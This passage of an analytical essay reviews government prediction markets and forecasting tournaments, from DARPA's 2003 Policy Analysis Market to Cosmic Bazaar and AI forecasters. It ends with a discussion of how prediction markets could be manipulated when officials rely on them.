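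In the version Hanson is best known for, a trader who moves an event's probability from *p* to *p*′ receives *b* · ln(*p*′/*p*) if the event happens and *b* · ln((1 − *p*′)/(1 − *p*)) if it does not, where *b* sets the size of the stakes. With *b* at $50, a trader who moves the price from 35% to 50% gains about $18 if the event happens and loses about $13 if it does not. This is a proper scoring rule, so it rewards trades that reflect what the trader believes. The sponsor pays for the improvement in the forecast. Hanson's team had budgeted $50,000 for these payments, which limited each bet to a few tens of dollars.

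### One day in July

On 28 July 2003, the Democratic senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan attacked the project at a press conference, calling it a "federal betting parlor on atrocities and terrorism" (Brooks and Rosenzweig, 2021, *Let's Bet on the Next Big Policy Crisis*). The next day's newspapers called the market "unbelievably stupid" and "grotesque", according to *Learning from Terrorism Markets* (Meirowitz and Tucker, 2004), and the Pentagon cancelled it the same day. John Poindexter, who ran the DARPA office responsible, resigned soon afterwards.

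Hanson says the senators were wrong to claim that people would be able to bet on individual terrorist attacks. He also says that nobody in Congress asked his team whether the charge was true or whether they could drop the offending parts, and that DARPA did not defend the project. He is right about the planned core of the market, but the project's publicity made the charge easy to believe. The website's sample screen listed the assassination of Yasser Arafat and a North Korean missile attack as colourful examples. Two months earlier, DARPA had described the research to Congress in terms of predicting a bioweapons attack on Israel.

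The market might not have survived even without the press conference. The Senate had already voted to end funding for Poindexter's office because of privacy concerns about another of its projects, which would have searched commercial databases for signs of terrorism. All of the office's research ended two months later.

Other critics objected to the idea itself. Stiglitz (2003), a Nobel laureate in economics, argued in *Terrorism* that a market on terrorism could not work whether or not trading was anonymous. He thought that anonymous trading would be open to manipulation, especially with few participants, and that people who knew something about terrorism would be reluctant to trade under their own names. He also asked why the government would want to reward people with such knowledge instead of investigating them. His argument is strong against contracts on terrorist attacks but much weaker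 against contracts on Saudi growth or Egyptian politics, where many people have useful knowledge and no reason to hide it.

Looney, a professor at the Naval Postgraduate School, similarly thinks the market would have worked best on general economic and political conditions and been much less useful for the immediate threats that concern intelligence agencies most. He also thinks DARPA oversold the theory that market prices reflect all available information. Advocates liked to point out that after the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, investors quickly singled out the company that had made the faulty part. But when Columbia broke up in 2003, shares in the company that had since bought that manufacturer fell by more than 11%, though investigators were soon looking at foam from a fuel tank made by another company.

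Looney suggested running a version of the market inside the government, open only to officials and perhaps a few selected outsiders. The intelligence agencies built something like it six years later.

### A market for people with security clearances

The Intelligence Community Prediction Market opened in 2010 on the US government's classified network. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence set it up with IARPA, the agency that funds research for the intelligence services. Participants traded in points instead of money, to avoid conflicts of interest. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) estimates that 4,300 people made 190,000 forecasts on the market.

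The journalist Sasha Ingber writes in *Foreign powers are using prediction markets to support their spies* that intelligence officers used classified information to place bets. The only reward was a place on a leaderboard. The main reason for running the market inside the government was that a public platform cannot offer access to secret information.

No agency took on the market permanently. The National Intelligence Council, which produces the agencies' joint assessments, managed it for a time and then handed it back to IARPA. IARPA's leaders decided that a research agency should not run a finished system, and the funding ran out in 2020. An official interviewed by Samotin and colleagues estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports ever cited the market, or one report for every 9,500 to 19,000 forecasts.

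### Were the market's forecasts better than intelligence reports?

Intelligence reports usually express uncertainty in words, such as "we assess with moderate confidence", so nobody can score them directly. To work around this, Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, extracted 99 forecasts from 41 reports and posted each forecast as a question on the classified market. The reports dated from October 2012 to May 2014, and each gave the agreed view of leading analysts from several agencies.

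To illustrate the method, they made up a passage saying that Country X will be at more risk of widespread violence because one group may confront another group's militia. The matching question asks whether fighting between the two groups will kill at least 100 people within a week before a given date. Of the 99 questions, 71 were this precise, and the other 28 kept the looser language of the reports.

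Five experienced analysts who had not written the reports then read them, though no single question went to all five. For each question, a reader gave four probabilities:

1. Their own forecast before reading the report.
2. The probability that the report implied, judging only from what it said.
3. The probability that the report implied in light of events since its publication.
4. Their own forecast after reading it.

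Stastny and Lehner used the second number, which they call the imputed probability, to stand for the report's forecast. They compared it with the market price on the day the reader submitted it.

The market was more accurate than the probabilities readers imputed to the reports. Its average absolute error, the distance between the probability and the outcome, was 0.302, against 0.416 for the imputed probabilities. On average, the market gave about 70% to what actually happened, and the imputed probabilities gave about 58%. The gap was similar on the precise questions (0.107) and the loose ones (0.127), so it does not seem to come from turning vague language into exact questions.

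The market also had newer information, because the reports were between 13 and 237 days old when the questions were posted. Stastny and Lehner think this explains at most part of the gap. If newer information were the main cause, the market's lead should have grown with the age of the report, but it shrank from 0.170 for the newest reports to 0.017 for those more than 50 days old. Readers who took recent events into account still had an average error of 0.394.

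Both sources predicted far too many events. The table shows how many events happened at each level of probability.

| Probability given | Reports, as readers understood them | Market |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 4 of 19 | 1 of 33 |
| 20–40% | 1 of 29 | 4 of 35 |
| 40–60% | 2 of 22 | 3 of 10 |
| 60–80% | 8 of 24 | 4 of 15 |
| 80–100% | 3 of 5 | 6 of 6 |

Only 18 of the 99 events happened. Intelligence reports concentrate on things that might go wrong, and most of those do not happen within a year. A forecaster who answered 0% to every question would have had an average absolute error of 0.18, well below the market's. That forecaster would never warn of anything, and absolute error is a poor measure because it rewards extreme forecasts. Still, the figure shows that the market was good only by comparison with the reports.

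### Why Mandel called it too soon to tell

Mandel (2019) recalculated the results as Brier scores and included the readers' own forecasts, which Stastny and Lehner had not compared with the market. Mandel is a psychologist at Canada's defence research agency and generally favours scoring intelligence forecasts.

| Forecast | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Market price | 0.188 |
| Reader's own forecast before reading the report | 0.194 |
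| What the report implied | 0.252 |
| What the report implied, given recent events | 0.238 |
| Reader's own forecast after reading the report | 0.150 |

Before reading the reports, the five analysts were as accurate as the market. Afterward they were slightly more accurate, though the difference was not statistically significant. Since analysts working alone matched the market, the study is only weak evidence that the market beat the reports because of how it combines opinions.

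Mandel also doubts that the imputed probabilities measure the reports at all. The readers had just written down their own forecasts and would have found it hard to put them aside. The correlation between their own forecasts and the imputed ones was 0.52. The readers also varied greatly in skill, with Brier scores ranging from 0.145 for the best to 0.362 for the worst, so five different readers might have made the reports look better or worse.

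Even if the market was better, factors other than the wisdom of crowds could explain why. Its participants volunteered, chose their own questions, decided when to update, and found out whether they had been right. Analysts who write reports usually have assigned topics and deadlines.

In *A response to Mandel's (2019) commentary on Stastny and Lehner (2018)*, Lehner and Stastny (2019) reply that some correlation is inevitable because both numbers are forecasts of the same event. Someone who guesses next year's monthly temperatures in Toronto and then copies out an official forecast will produce two closely related lists, even though the guesses did not bias the copying. To separate this correlation from bias, they compared each reader's imputed probabilities with other readers' personal forecasts, which could not have influenced them. The average correlation was 0.43 within the same reader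 and 0.26 between different readers. Squaring these gives the share of variation explained, 18% and 7%, so the readers' own views account for roughly 12% of the variation in the imputed probabilities.

They also argue that a report has no hidden "true" probability, because its writers may never have had a number in mind, and that what matters is what readers take away from it. This defence is reasonable, and the readers' disagreement supports it. On 22 of the 83 questions that at least two people answered, their imputed probabilities were at least 50 percentage points apart. One official could read such a report and think a crisis was unlikely while another thought it was likely.

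The reply does not address Mandel's point about the readers' own accuracy. The readers' first forecasts had a larger absolute error than the market's (0.371 against 0.302), but the two tied on the Brier score, which is the better measure. The study is therefore good evidence that written reports, as officials read them, are less accurate than explicit probabilities, but it does little to show that the probabilities have to come from a market. Asking experienced analysts to write down a number might have brought most of the improvement.

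The analysis in the reports still seemed to help readers who disagreed with the forecasts. In 37 cases, a reader moved their own forecast in the opposite direction from the report's conclusion, and in 32 of these the new forecast was more accurate.

Mandel proposed a cleaner test in which analysts working as usual and market participants would answer the same questions. The market closed the year after he published the proposal, and no such test seems to be public.

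### Tournaments for forecasters

IARPA's best-known project was the Aggregative Contingent Estimation programme (ACE), which ran from 2010 to 2015. It paid several research teams to find the best way to combine many people's forecasts of world events, and scored the teams against one another. The Good Judgment Project, led by Mellers and Tetlock, won and made superforecasters widely known.

Samotin and colleagues credit the success of the Good Judgment Project's prediction poll to three practices. The project trained volunteers to avoid common biases and to start from base rates, meaning how often similar events have happened in the past. It also put them into teams and used an algorithm to identify the best forecasters and give their predictions more weight.

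Choosing forecasters by their past accuracy works only if accurate forecasters stay accurate. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, report growing evidence that they tend to. In the two tournament seasons they studied, intelligence tests taken beforehand also predicted accuracy, which could help an agency choose forecasters who don't yet have a track record.

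Samotin and colleagues write that ACE's forecasts were more accurate than the classified market's, even though its volunteers came from the public. The agencies circulated the project's training materials to their analysts, but none of the 25 national security professionals Samotin and colleagues interviewed knew of any attempt to put the poll's forecasts into a finished intelligence report. The company Good Judgment is the project's commercial successor.

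IARPA also paid for another attempt at Hanson's idea of betting on combinations of events. Hanson was a principal architect of two such markets, DAGGRE and SciCast, between 2010 and 2015, according to the Foresight Institute's *Robin D Hanson*. SciCast asked the public to forecast events and innovations in science and technology, and its partners included the American Association for the Advancement of Science, according to George Mason University's *SciCast Crowdsources Forecasts on Science and Technology Events and Innovations* (2014).

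The Hybrid Forecasting Competition came next. It tested systems that combined human forecasters with software, a precursor to today's AI forecasters. It was under way when Mandel wrote in 2019, and Brooks and Rosenzweig listed it as still running in July 2021. There is no sign that it is running now, and it does not seem to have produced a comparison with ordinary intelligence reports. Mandel also mentions another IARPA programme from that time, Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings, which concerned what would have happened under different conditions.

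### The public platform that ended at RAND

The American platform closest to AI policy was public. Georgetown University's CSET started it as Foretell, a prediction poll on technology and security. It then moved to a University of Maryland research laboratory under the name INFER. RAND took it over in 2024 and relaunched it that September as the RAND Forecasting Initiative. RAND (2024) said it aimed to become the world's leading crowd forecasting enterprise on critical US policy questions.

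Several thousand analysts, subject experts and members of the public took part over the platform's life. According to INFER's *Looking back* (2023), their forecasts gave US government officials an outside perspective on wars, supply chains and generative AI. This does not establish that the forecasts changed any decision. RAND states on the platform's website, now a read-only archive, that the programme has concluded.

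The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* had urged the incoming US administration to resume crowd forecasting for intelligence analysis, and named the RAND platform as one of two candidates to develop a pilot. RAND is still working on forecasting. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) advises analysts on adding forecasting to methods they already use, such as scenario planning.

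### Britain's Cosmic Bazaar

The British government launched a forecasting tournament, Cosmic Bazaar, in April 2020. The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, the office that sets standards for British intelligence analysis, ran it. Diplomats, police officers, spies and other civil servants forecast, for example, whether China would invade Taiwan by a certain date and how far Covid rates would fall. In its first year, 1,300 people from 41 government departments and elsewhere made more than 10,000 forecasts, according to The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar*. By February 2023 the number of forecasters had reached 2,000.

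The best evidence that the tournament was useful is an anecdote from the same article, copied into the forum thread *Maybe the US needs it's own 'forecasting tournament'*. Answers to an October 2020 question on Mozambique suggested that the danger from jihadists there was greater than officials had thought. This led others to look more closely, and the warning proved right. Officials said that Covid was taking up so much attention that they tended to miss slower or more distant problems. In this case the tournament helped by directing attention to a neglected country, which a Brier score would not measure. There seem to be no public figures on the tournament's accuracy.

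INFER (2023) announced that the two platforms would run the same questions about critical science and technology and compare the results. The comparison could have shown whether civil servants with access to government information forecast better than a public crowd, but the results do not seem to be public either.

The British government still wanted a platform in August 2024, when the Cabinet Office (2024) published a notice seeking an off-the-shelf system for combining numerical forecasts on high-priority questions. Adam Siegel told Ingber that Cosmic Bazaar had since ended, but that the work might restart through the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank. Siegel co-founded Cultivate Labs, which wrote the software for Cosmic Bazaar, the RAND platform and the American classified market.

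### What governments use in late 2026

Siegel also described several platforms abroad that are still active. In Sweden, members of the public use a site called Glimt to answer questions from Ukrainian officials, and he says the results feed into some of Kyiv's analysis of open sources. In Germany, the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a private foundation, runs a platform to support European governments. It first holds workshops with officials on a broad subject, such as the future of NATO's eastern flank, then turns the warning signs they identify into forecasting questions. Japan uses forecasting on the politics of the moon, including mining there. Siegel knows these projects well, but his company sells forecasting software, so he has an interest in presenting the field as healthy.

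The German approach starts from officials' own concerns, so the forecasts are more likely to answer a question somebody in government has. It would suit an issue such as AI licensing, where officials first have to work out what to ask.

The United States now has large commercial prediction markets instead of a government one. Shayne Coplan founded Polymarket after coming across Hanson's work in 2019, according to Truthdig's *What Are the Chances*, and by April 2026 Polymarket and its rival Kalshi were handling nearly $24 billion of trades a month. Geopolitics is a small part of this trading. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Ultimate Price of Prediction Markets* puts the total for geopolitical questions since 2022 at a little over $1 billion.

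The Preamble's *A Casino for Military Intelligence* reports that a military intelligence bulletin advocated including Polymarket data in assessments of threats to national security. However, there is little public evidence that any agency routinely uses prediction market prices.

Commercial prices are free to officials but are a poor substitute for the classified market. Officials cannot count on anyone trading the questions they care about, and traders may be exploiting secrets or trying to move the price. The accuracy of the prices also needs to be checked over many questions. In August 2026, Polymarket gave Francesca Hong a 96% chance of winning the Democratic primary for governor of Wisconsin, and she lost. That one miss is weak evidence that the prices are inaccurate, since about one in 25 forecasts of 96% should fail.

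The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, also has doubts about an agency reopening a market of its own. It points out that a market open to many analysts is hard to reconcile with rules that limit who may see which secrets. It also cites evidence that markets on subjects other than sport are more accurate when people bet real money, which intelligence officers could not do. Other studies have found play-money markets about as accurate, and the American market ran on points for ten years.

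No government seems to have said publicly that it relies on AI forecasters for its decisions. The platforms that Siegel describes collect forecasts from people.

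## Why do accurate forecasts go unused, and could AI forecasters change that?

Thousands of American intelligence staff traded on the classified market, but by one official's estimate no more than 20 finished reports ever cited it. To find out why, Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals between June 2021 and May 2022 who had used or knew about the market or the ACE tournament. The interviewees had a median of 12 years in government, and their jobs ranged from regional analyst to National Security Advisor.

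The researchers began with five possible explanations and checked which of them fitted each person's answers. Most people's answers fitted more than one.

| Barrier | Interviewees who raised it | Typical complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 15 of 25 | Analysts gain nothing by using the tools, and no office is responsible for them |
| Lack of interest | 14 of 25 | Decision-makers do not see what to do with a probability |
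| Little knowledge of how accurate the tools are | 12 of 25 | Analysts and their readers have not seen the track record |
| Difficulty of use | 2 of 25 | Busy analysts have no time to try a new platform |
| Lack of transparency | 2 of 25 | People distrust a method they cannot follow |

Some analysts may have seen the market as a threat. It gave junior and senior analysts' forecasts equal weight, and one interviewee thought mid-level officials would fear having a record of where they had been wrong. Others saw no use for it. One interviewee said that most high-stakes choices do not depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. An analyst who never used the platforms had assumed their users were bored people "who did not have an actual job".

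The counts for the top and third barriers differ by only three people, so the order of the top three means little. The main question asked how new forecasting projects could become permanent, and the researchers inferred the barriers from the answers. They recruited largely through their own contacts in forecasting, so the participants probably think better of these tools than most officials do. As the researchers acknowledge, the counts for difficulty and transparency may be low only because few analysts got far enough to run into those problems.

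Samotin and colleagues consider lack of interest the most fundamental barrier. Their interviewees thought analysts would have a reason to supply forecasts if just one senior "champion", preferably someone who controls money, asked for them. One interviewee suggested putting a few forecasts in the President's Daily Brief, because other offices would want their work to appear there too.

### What a five-minute forecast changes

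AI most obviously makes forecasts easier to get and understand, but hardly any interviewees named difficulty with either as a barrier. If they are right, those improvements alone would not have saved the classified market. AI may do more to address lack of interest, because it changes which questions are worth asking.

In his Astral Codex Ten essay, Alexander reports that FutureSearch's system forecast whether the rate of colds would halve in five minutes, citing 212 sources and using $8 in credits. He estimates that the human alternative would take weeks of research and cost tens of thousands of dollars. For the price of one $20,000 panel, an agency could buy 2,500 AI forecasts. De Neufville says a language model can do a week of his research and analysis in half an hour. FutureSearch gave Alexander the trial and de Neufville works with a rival company, but even if these figures were off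 by a factor of ten, AI forecasts would still be much cheaper and faster.

The $8 does not include the cost of checking the work. An official who spent two minutes on each of the 212 sources would need about seven hours, so officials would check only a handful or rely on the system's record on other questions.

When a forecast costs as much as a consultant's report, an agency asks for only a few and settles the wording in advance. The Federation of American Scientists wanted officials from the National Security Council and the Defense Department to help write the questions, so that the answers would be relevant to their decisions. With an AI forecaster, those officials could write their own questions, read the answers and ask more. FutureSearch's system ended its answer about colds by offering to forecast a 25% reduction by 2035, an easier target, or to rank the technical approaches by their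 likely effect. A causal forecast might need all 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no variables, which would cost about $8,200 at the same price of about $8 each.

De Neufville thinks that working out how to use forecasts may now be harder than making them accurate. In his view, the probability of a single outcome is mostly useful to academics who study accuracy. Decision-makers have to compare many alternatives, and they need to know why an outcome is likely and what would change its probability.

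The 18% forecast for an AI licensing law discussed earlier shows what he means. An adviser can do little with the number alone, but more than three-quarters of that probability comes from scenarios in which a serious accident happens. The most useful preparation might therefore be a good draft bill, ready for the weeks after an accident, when Congress would otherwise write one in a hurry.

One of Samotin and colleagues' interviewees made the same complaint about the American platforms, which did not systematically collect forecasters' reasons. Readers struggled to interpret the numbers without those reasons.

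Still, a number alone can be enough when an official knows the break-even point. Suppose preparing for an event costs $30 million and saves $100 million if the event happens. Preparing pays if the chance is above 30%, so it is worth doing at 40% but not at 20%. If preparing costs only $5 million, it pays at both probabilities, and the interviewee who saw no use in the distinction would be right.

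A good explanation can also make a bad forecast convincing. In Chai and colleagues' check, AI runs with flawed reasoning did about as well as the others, so good reasoning may be weak evidence that a forecast is right. An official who asks what would change a forecast is asking for a conditional forecast, and AI systems have done worse on those than on ordinary ones.

### Do officials act on the numbers they get?

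Textbooks on intelligence warn that numerical probabilities look more scientific than they are, which might make leaders too willing to act. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this on 407 officials at two American military colleges, most of them officers around the rank of colonel. The officials read about fictional decisions, such as whether to attempt a hostage rescue. Some saw the analysts' probabilities in words, such as "likely", and others in numbers, such as 65%. They then rated their support for acting now and for waiting for more information, each on a seven-point scale.

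One group of 199 officials saw only a hostage rescue with middling odds.

| | Probabilities in words | Probabilities in numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Support for acting | 5.33 | 4.52 |
| Support for waiting for more information | 3.14 | 4.11 |

Both differences are about half a standard deviation, a moderate effect. The other 208 officials saw three kinds of decision. On the same version of the hostage rescue, numbers lowered their support for acting by 0.92 points, much as in the first group. Across all their scenarios, however, the average change was only 0.10 points, which could easily be chance. Numbers made officials more cautious in one situation, had little effect in the others, and did not consistently increase support for acting in any of them. More caution is not always better, since a hostage can die while officials wait.

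The officials generally supported missions with good odds and opposed those with poor ones, whatever format the probabilities came in. This is some evidence that decision-makers have at least some interest in probabilities, though officials reading a one-page scenario have little other information to use.

Advice has less influence on people who have already made up their minds. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked 70 American national security professionals and 301 members of the public to make three forecasts, including whether Britain would formally begin to leave the EU before July 2017, and to estimate a man's weight from a photograph. The researchers then showed everyone the same advice, telling some people that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people, and let them revise their answers.

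The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice. Someone who first says 40%, sees advice of 60% and changes to 46% has moved 30% of the way, which is typical in research on advice. The professionals moved less than that, and 0.6 standard deviations less than the public. The public gave more weight to advice from the algorithm than to advice from people, while the professionals heavily discounted both.

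The professionals ended up less accurate than the public when the advice supposedly came from an algorithm. This result depends on only three forecasts, though, and the advice for one of them was badly wrong, giving a 12% chance to an event that happened. The advice was also a bare number with no reasons or track record. De Neufville would expect officials to ignore such a number, so the experiment is weak evidence of how they would treat an AI forecast that comes with an explanation.

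Officials may ignore advice partly because they are overconfident. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, analysed more than 60,000 probability judgments by 1,894 military and civilian officials from over 40 NATO allies and partners. Statements they considered 90% likely were true only 57% of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of them would have done better by answering 50% to every question. An official used to feeling 90% sure is likely to find an accurate forecast of 60% timid and unhelpful.

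These were quick survey answers, mostly about current facts, so they measure intuition more than considered analysis. But officials also rely on intuition when they hear a forecast in a briefing. Participants who spent two minutes reading about how overconfident earlier groups had been did better, averaging 0.274 against 0.291 for those who had not. Both scores are worse than always answering 50%.

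Elected politicians may be more receptive. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2019) reports experiments across 2,150 Brazilian municipalities, in which mayors and other officials were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations and updated their beliefs in response. Those evaluations described what a policy had already achieved, which is easier to trust than a prediction. No published experiment seems to have given officials an AI forecast with its reasoning and then tracked a real decision.

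### Whether people would trust a machine's forecast

Alexander gives several reasons to hope that people will listen to AI forecasters more than to human ones. When a person says a candidate has an 11% chance, many listeners think the number sounds fake, but science fiction has taught them to expect that sort of precision from machines. They may also be less likely to suspect a machine of political bias. A company's AI can build a reputation under one name, whereas anyone who cites superforecasters first has to explain what they are. An AI forecaster also has no money at stake, unlike a trader in a prediction market who might exploit the wording of a question.

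The first of these reasons has some support. In Logg and colleagues' experiment, members of the public gave identical advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm. In another of their experiments, 88% of people chose to bet on an algorithm's estimate rather than a stranger's, but only 66% chose it over their own. Officials usually compare a forecast with their own judgment, so the 66% figure is probably more relevant to them.

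The preference for algorithms may also be fragile. Logg and colleagues discuss earlier research in which people lost some of their preference for an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will be wrong about one in ten times when it gives a 90% probability, and a minister may remember one such miss for years.

Alexander also has doubts. Governments already pursue policies that no well-informed person really supports, so he sees no obvious reason why one more expert opinion should stop them. He also sees smart people on social media repeat false claims that they could quickly correct by asking a chatbot. He himself set aside AI forecasts that a US-China treaty was unlikely, because he thought the question was too unusual. Officials could reject any unwelcome forecast for the same reason, since most important decisions are unusual in some way.

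In his more hopeful scenario, AI could gradually earn, with a run of good calls, the public trust that experts lost after some bad ones in the late 2010s and early 2020s. However, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes research finding that people are often overconfident in AI but grow more cautious about algorithms as the stakes rise. Officials might therefore accept AI forecasts too readily on routine matters and resist them on high-stakes questions like licensing.

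### Scores, ownership and secrets

Analysts could quote an AI forecast without putting their own records at risk, which makes it less threatening than a prediction market in which they would have to trade. But they still have to write their own assessments. Once a machine can forecast every question in a report for a few dollars, anyone can compare its forecasts with those assessments, even on topics that would never have attracted a crowd of forecasters. That would give officials who feared a record of their mistakes more reason to worry.

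Friedman's study suggests a gentler way to start. The military colleges ran the survey as part of their courses and gave participants individual feedback, and participation exceeded 90% in most groups. Canada has gone further by evaluating real assessments. Friedman cites an analysis of 1,514 forecasts by the Canadian government's Middle East intelligence analysts, which found that the analysts were too cautious. Most national security agencies don't collect such data systematically, and a better forecasting system will not make them start.

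Agencies could require analysts to mention crowd forecasts in their reports and explain any disagreement. Samotin and colleagues asked interviewees whether analysts should have to do this, and 60% said yes. One thought it would stop people from cherry-picking the analysis as it went up the chain of command. Opponents expected analysts to resist the requirement or treat it as a formality. AI makes the requirement practical because nobody has to recruit a crowd for each question. The agency would still choose the system and write the questions, though, and could word them to favour its own view.

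Some office would also have to run the system. Ten interviewees named the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and eight named the National Intelligence Council, which had already given up the classified market once. The interviewees unanimously wanted allies to take part, because people from other countries start from different assumptions. AI forecasters might not provide the same variety of assumptions, since most of them run on the same few models.

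Interviewees disagreed more about whether the platform should be classified. Of the 18 who gave an opinion, nine wanted only an unclassified platform, three wanted only a classified one, and six wanted both. A public platform attracts more forecasters, while a classified one is harder for hostile states to manipulate and less likely to leak.

An AI forecaster would make this choice easier in one respect, because it doesn't need a crowd of people with security clearances. An agency could run an open-weight model on its own classified computers and let it read secret reports. But forecasting systems depend heavily on searching the web, so someone would have to bring fresh public information into the closed network. The agency could instead send its questions to a commercial service, but that would show the company what the government is worried about.

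Rules on who may see which secrets would cause problems even inside the closed network. A model that had read reports from several restricted programmes might reveal one programme's secrets to an official cleared only for another. The probability alone would usually be safe to pass on, but the sources and reasoning, which de Neufville considers the useful part, would be the hardest to share.

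## Can prediction markets and public indicators be manipulated when governments rely on them?

Once officials act on a forecast, other people have a reason to tamper with it. Stiglitz raised this danger when the Pentagon proposed its Policy Analysis Market in 2003, and far more money now rides on such prices. There are four ways to attack a prediction market:

- Moving the price. A trader buys or sells contracts to change the probability that officials see.
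- Trading on secret knowledge. An insider bets on something that other traders do not know. The price usually becomes more accurate, but the trade can give away the secret.
- Changing the event. Someone who holds contracts makes the event happen, or prevents it.
- Corrupting the source that decides the outcome. The event itself stays the same, but someone alters the report, map or vote that settles the contract.

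Forecasts also draw on benchmark scores, company disclosures and news reports, which people can game or plant.

### What it costs to move a price

The cost is easiest to work out for Hanson's automated market maker, in which the number *b* sets how much money it takes to move the price. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, gives the formulas. Suppose *b* is 1,000, the price is 20%, and an attacker wants officials to see 50%. The attacker has to buy about 1,386 contracts, each of which pays $1 if the event happens. The price climbs from 20 to 50 cents along the way, so the total bill is:

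1,000 × ln(0.8/0.5) ≈ $470

If the event does not happen, the attacker loses the $470. If it does, the contracts pay $1,386, for a profit of $916. If 20% was the right probability, the expected loss is 0.8 × $470 − 0.2 × $916, or about $193.

All of these amounts grow in proportion to *b*, and so does the most that the market's sponsor can lose.

| Liquidity (*b*) | Cash needed to go from 20% to 50% | Attacker's expected loss if 20% is right | Sponsor's maximum loss, if the market opened at 50% |
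|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $470 | $193 | $693 |
| 100,000 | $47,000 | $19,300 | $69,300 |
| 10 million | $4.7 million | $1.9 million | $6.9 million |

In *Hanson's Automated Market Maker* (2009), Berg and Proebsting, who ran many such markets at Microsoft, call choosing the liquidity parameter *b* a "vexing problem". If *b* is too low, every trade makes the price swing wildly, and if it is too high, the price hardly moves even when traders have learned something.

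A state could gain far more than these sums. Suppose a foreign government stands to lose $500 million from new American export controls on chips, and a false price has a 1% chance of stopping them. The attack has an expected value of $5 million to that government, so it would be profitable unless *b* is above about 26 million. With *b* that high, the sponsor could lose up to $18 million on a single question, and few agencies would pay that for more than a handful of questions.

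The $193 covers only one push. If other traders return the price to 20%, the attacker has to pay again. Restoring the false price every hour for a month would take 720 pushes and cost about $139,000, even with *b* at 1,000. The attacker's expected loss is the expected profit of the traders who correct the price. If nobody corrects it, the attacker can later sell the contracts back at the prices they paid and lose nothing. Protection against manipulation therefore depends mainly on other traders noticing the false price and correcting it.

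### How long a false price lasts

Hanson and Oprea (2009) argue in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* that manipulators can make prices more accurate. A manipulator loses money on average to better-informed traders, which gives them a reason to trade and to do more research. In the paper's model, traders are unsure what price a manipulator wants but allow for possible manipulation, so the manipulator's average target has no effect on the price. Hanson's blog post *Rah Price Manipulators* adds that the claim about accuracy describes what to expect beforehand, when everyone can adjust, and that a manipulator's trades still make the price less accurate if nobody else reacts.

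Evidence from election markets mostly supports the theory. *Manipulating Political Stock Markets* (Rhode and Strumpf, 2006) examines a trader who, on 15 October 2004, sold contracts on George W. Bush's re-election on the betting site TradeSports. The price fell from 54 to 10 in three minutes, but three minutes after the selling stopped, the effect was no longer statistically detectable. An attack a month earlier took about 45 minutes to wear off. In the New York betting markets of 1880 to 1944, where party operatives bet openly, prices recovered within days. Rhode and Strumpf also placed random bets on a 2000 presidential market, and prices typically recovered within hours.

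The October attacker may still have got what they wanted. About $20,000 in trades drew press coverage, including in the *Wall Street Journal*, where a full-page advertisement would have cost $200,000. News archives can also preserve a false price for years, even if it lasted only a few minutes.

Small markets behave differently. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) studied 817 markets, many of them about AI, on Manifold, which mostly runs on play money that users could convert into charitable donations at the time. They raised the price by five points in a random third of the markets, lowered it by five points in another third, and left the rest alone, so the gap between the raised and lowered groups started at ten points.

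| Time since the bets | Remaining gap between the groups |
|---|---|
| 1 week | 7.5 points |
| 30 days | 6.9 points |
| 60 days | 5.6 points |

More than half of the effect remained after two months, and no push cost more than about $2. Markets with more traders, more activity or a matching question on Metaculus were harder to move. A follow-up using a currency that users could exchange for dollars gave broadly similar results.

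The two sets of findings are compatible. A presidential election market has thousands of attentive traders and a steady supply of polls, while the typical Manifold market had 27 traders when the experiment began. The size of the price change may matter too. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that their price changes lasted because the new prices still looked plausible, whereas a 44-point crash would not look plausible. A market on whether Congress will pass a licensing law by a certain date probably has more in common with the small markets, so an attacker trying to mislead an official would do best to shift the price modestly on a question with few traders.

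Manipulators with enough money can also overwhelm the correction. In a laboratory experiment, Deck, Lin and Porter (2011), in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, found that well-funded manipulators could make a market's prices uninformative and mislead people who based forecasts on them. Outside the laboratory, it is hard to tell whether a trader is manipulating the price or sincerely believes in the bet. Rothschild and Sethi (2015), in *Wishful Thinking, Manipulation, and the Wisdom of Crowds*, examined every trade in the betting site Intrade's market on the 2012 presidential election. They found that one large trader, who lost millions of dollars by repeatedly buying Mitt Romney contracts, might have been trying to keep the contracts' price up.

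In October 2024, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that four Polymarket accounts had bet about $30 million on Donald Trump winning the presidential election, and many people suspected an attempt to make his victory look inevitable. The accounts belonged to a French trader who said he only wanted to make money. He had commissioned private polls that asked people how their neighbours would vote, and he won his bets. An official watching the price that month could not have known whether it reflected an attempt to manipulate it or better polling.

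An attacker may be able to undermine a prediction market without moving its price. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2022), in *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets*, found that suspicion of manipulation led experimental decision-makers to distrust the market and choose worse policies, even when nobody had manipulated it. A hostile state could therefore make a good market useless to officials by letting them catch it tampering.

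### Fake volume

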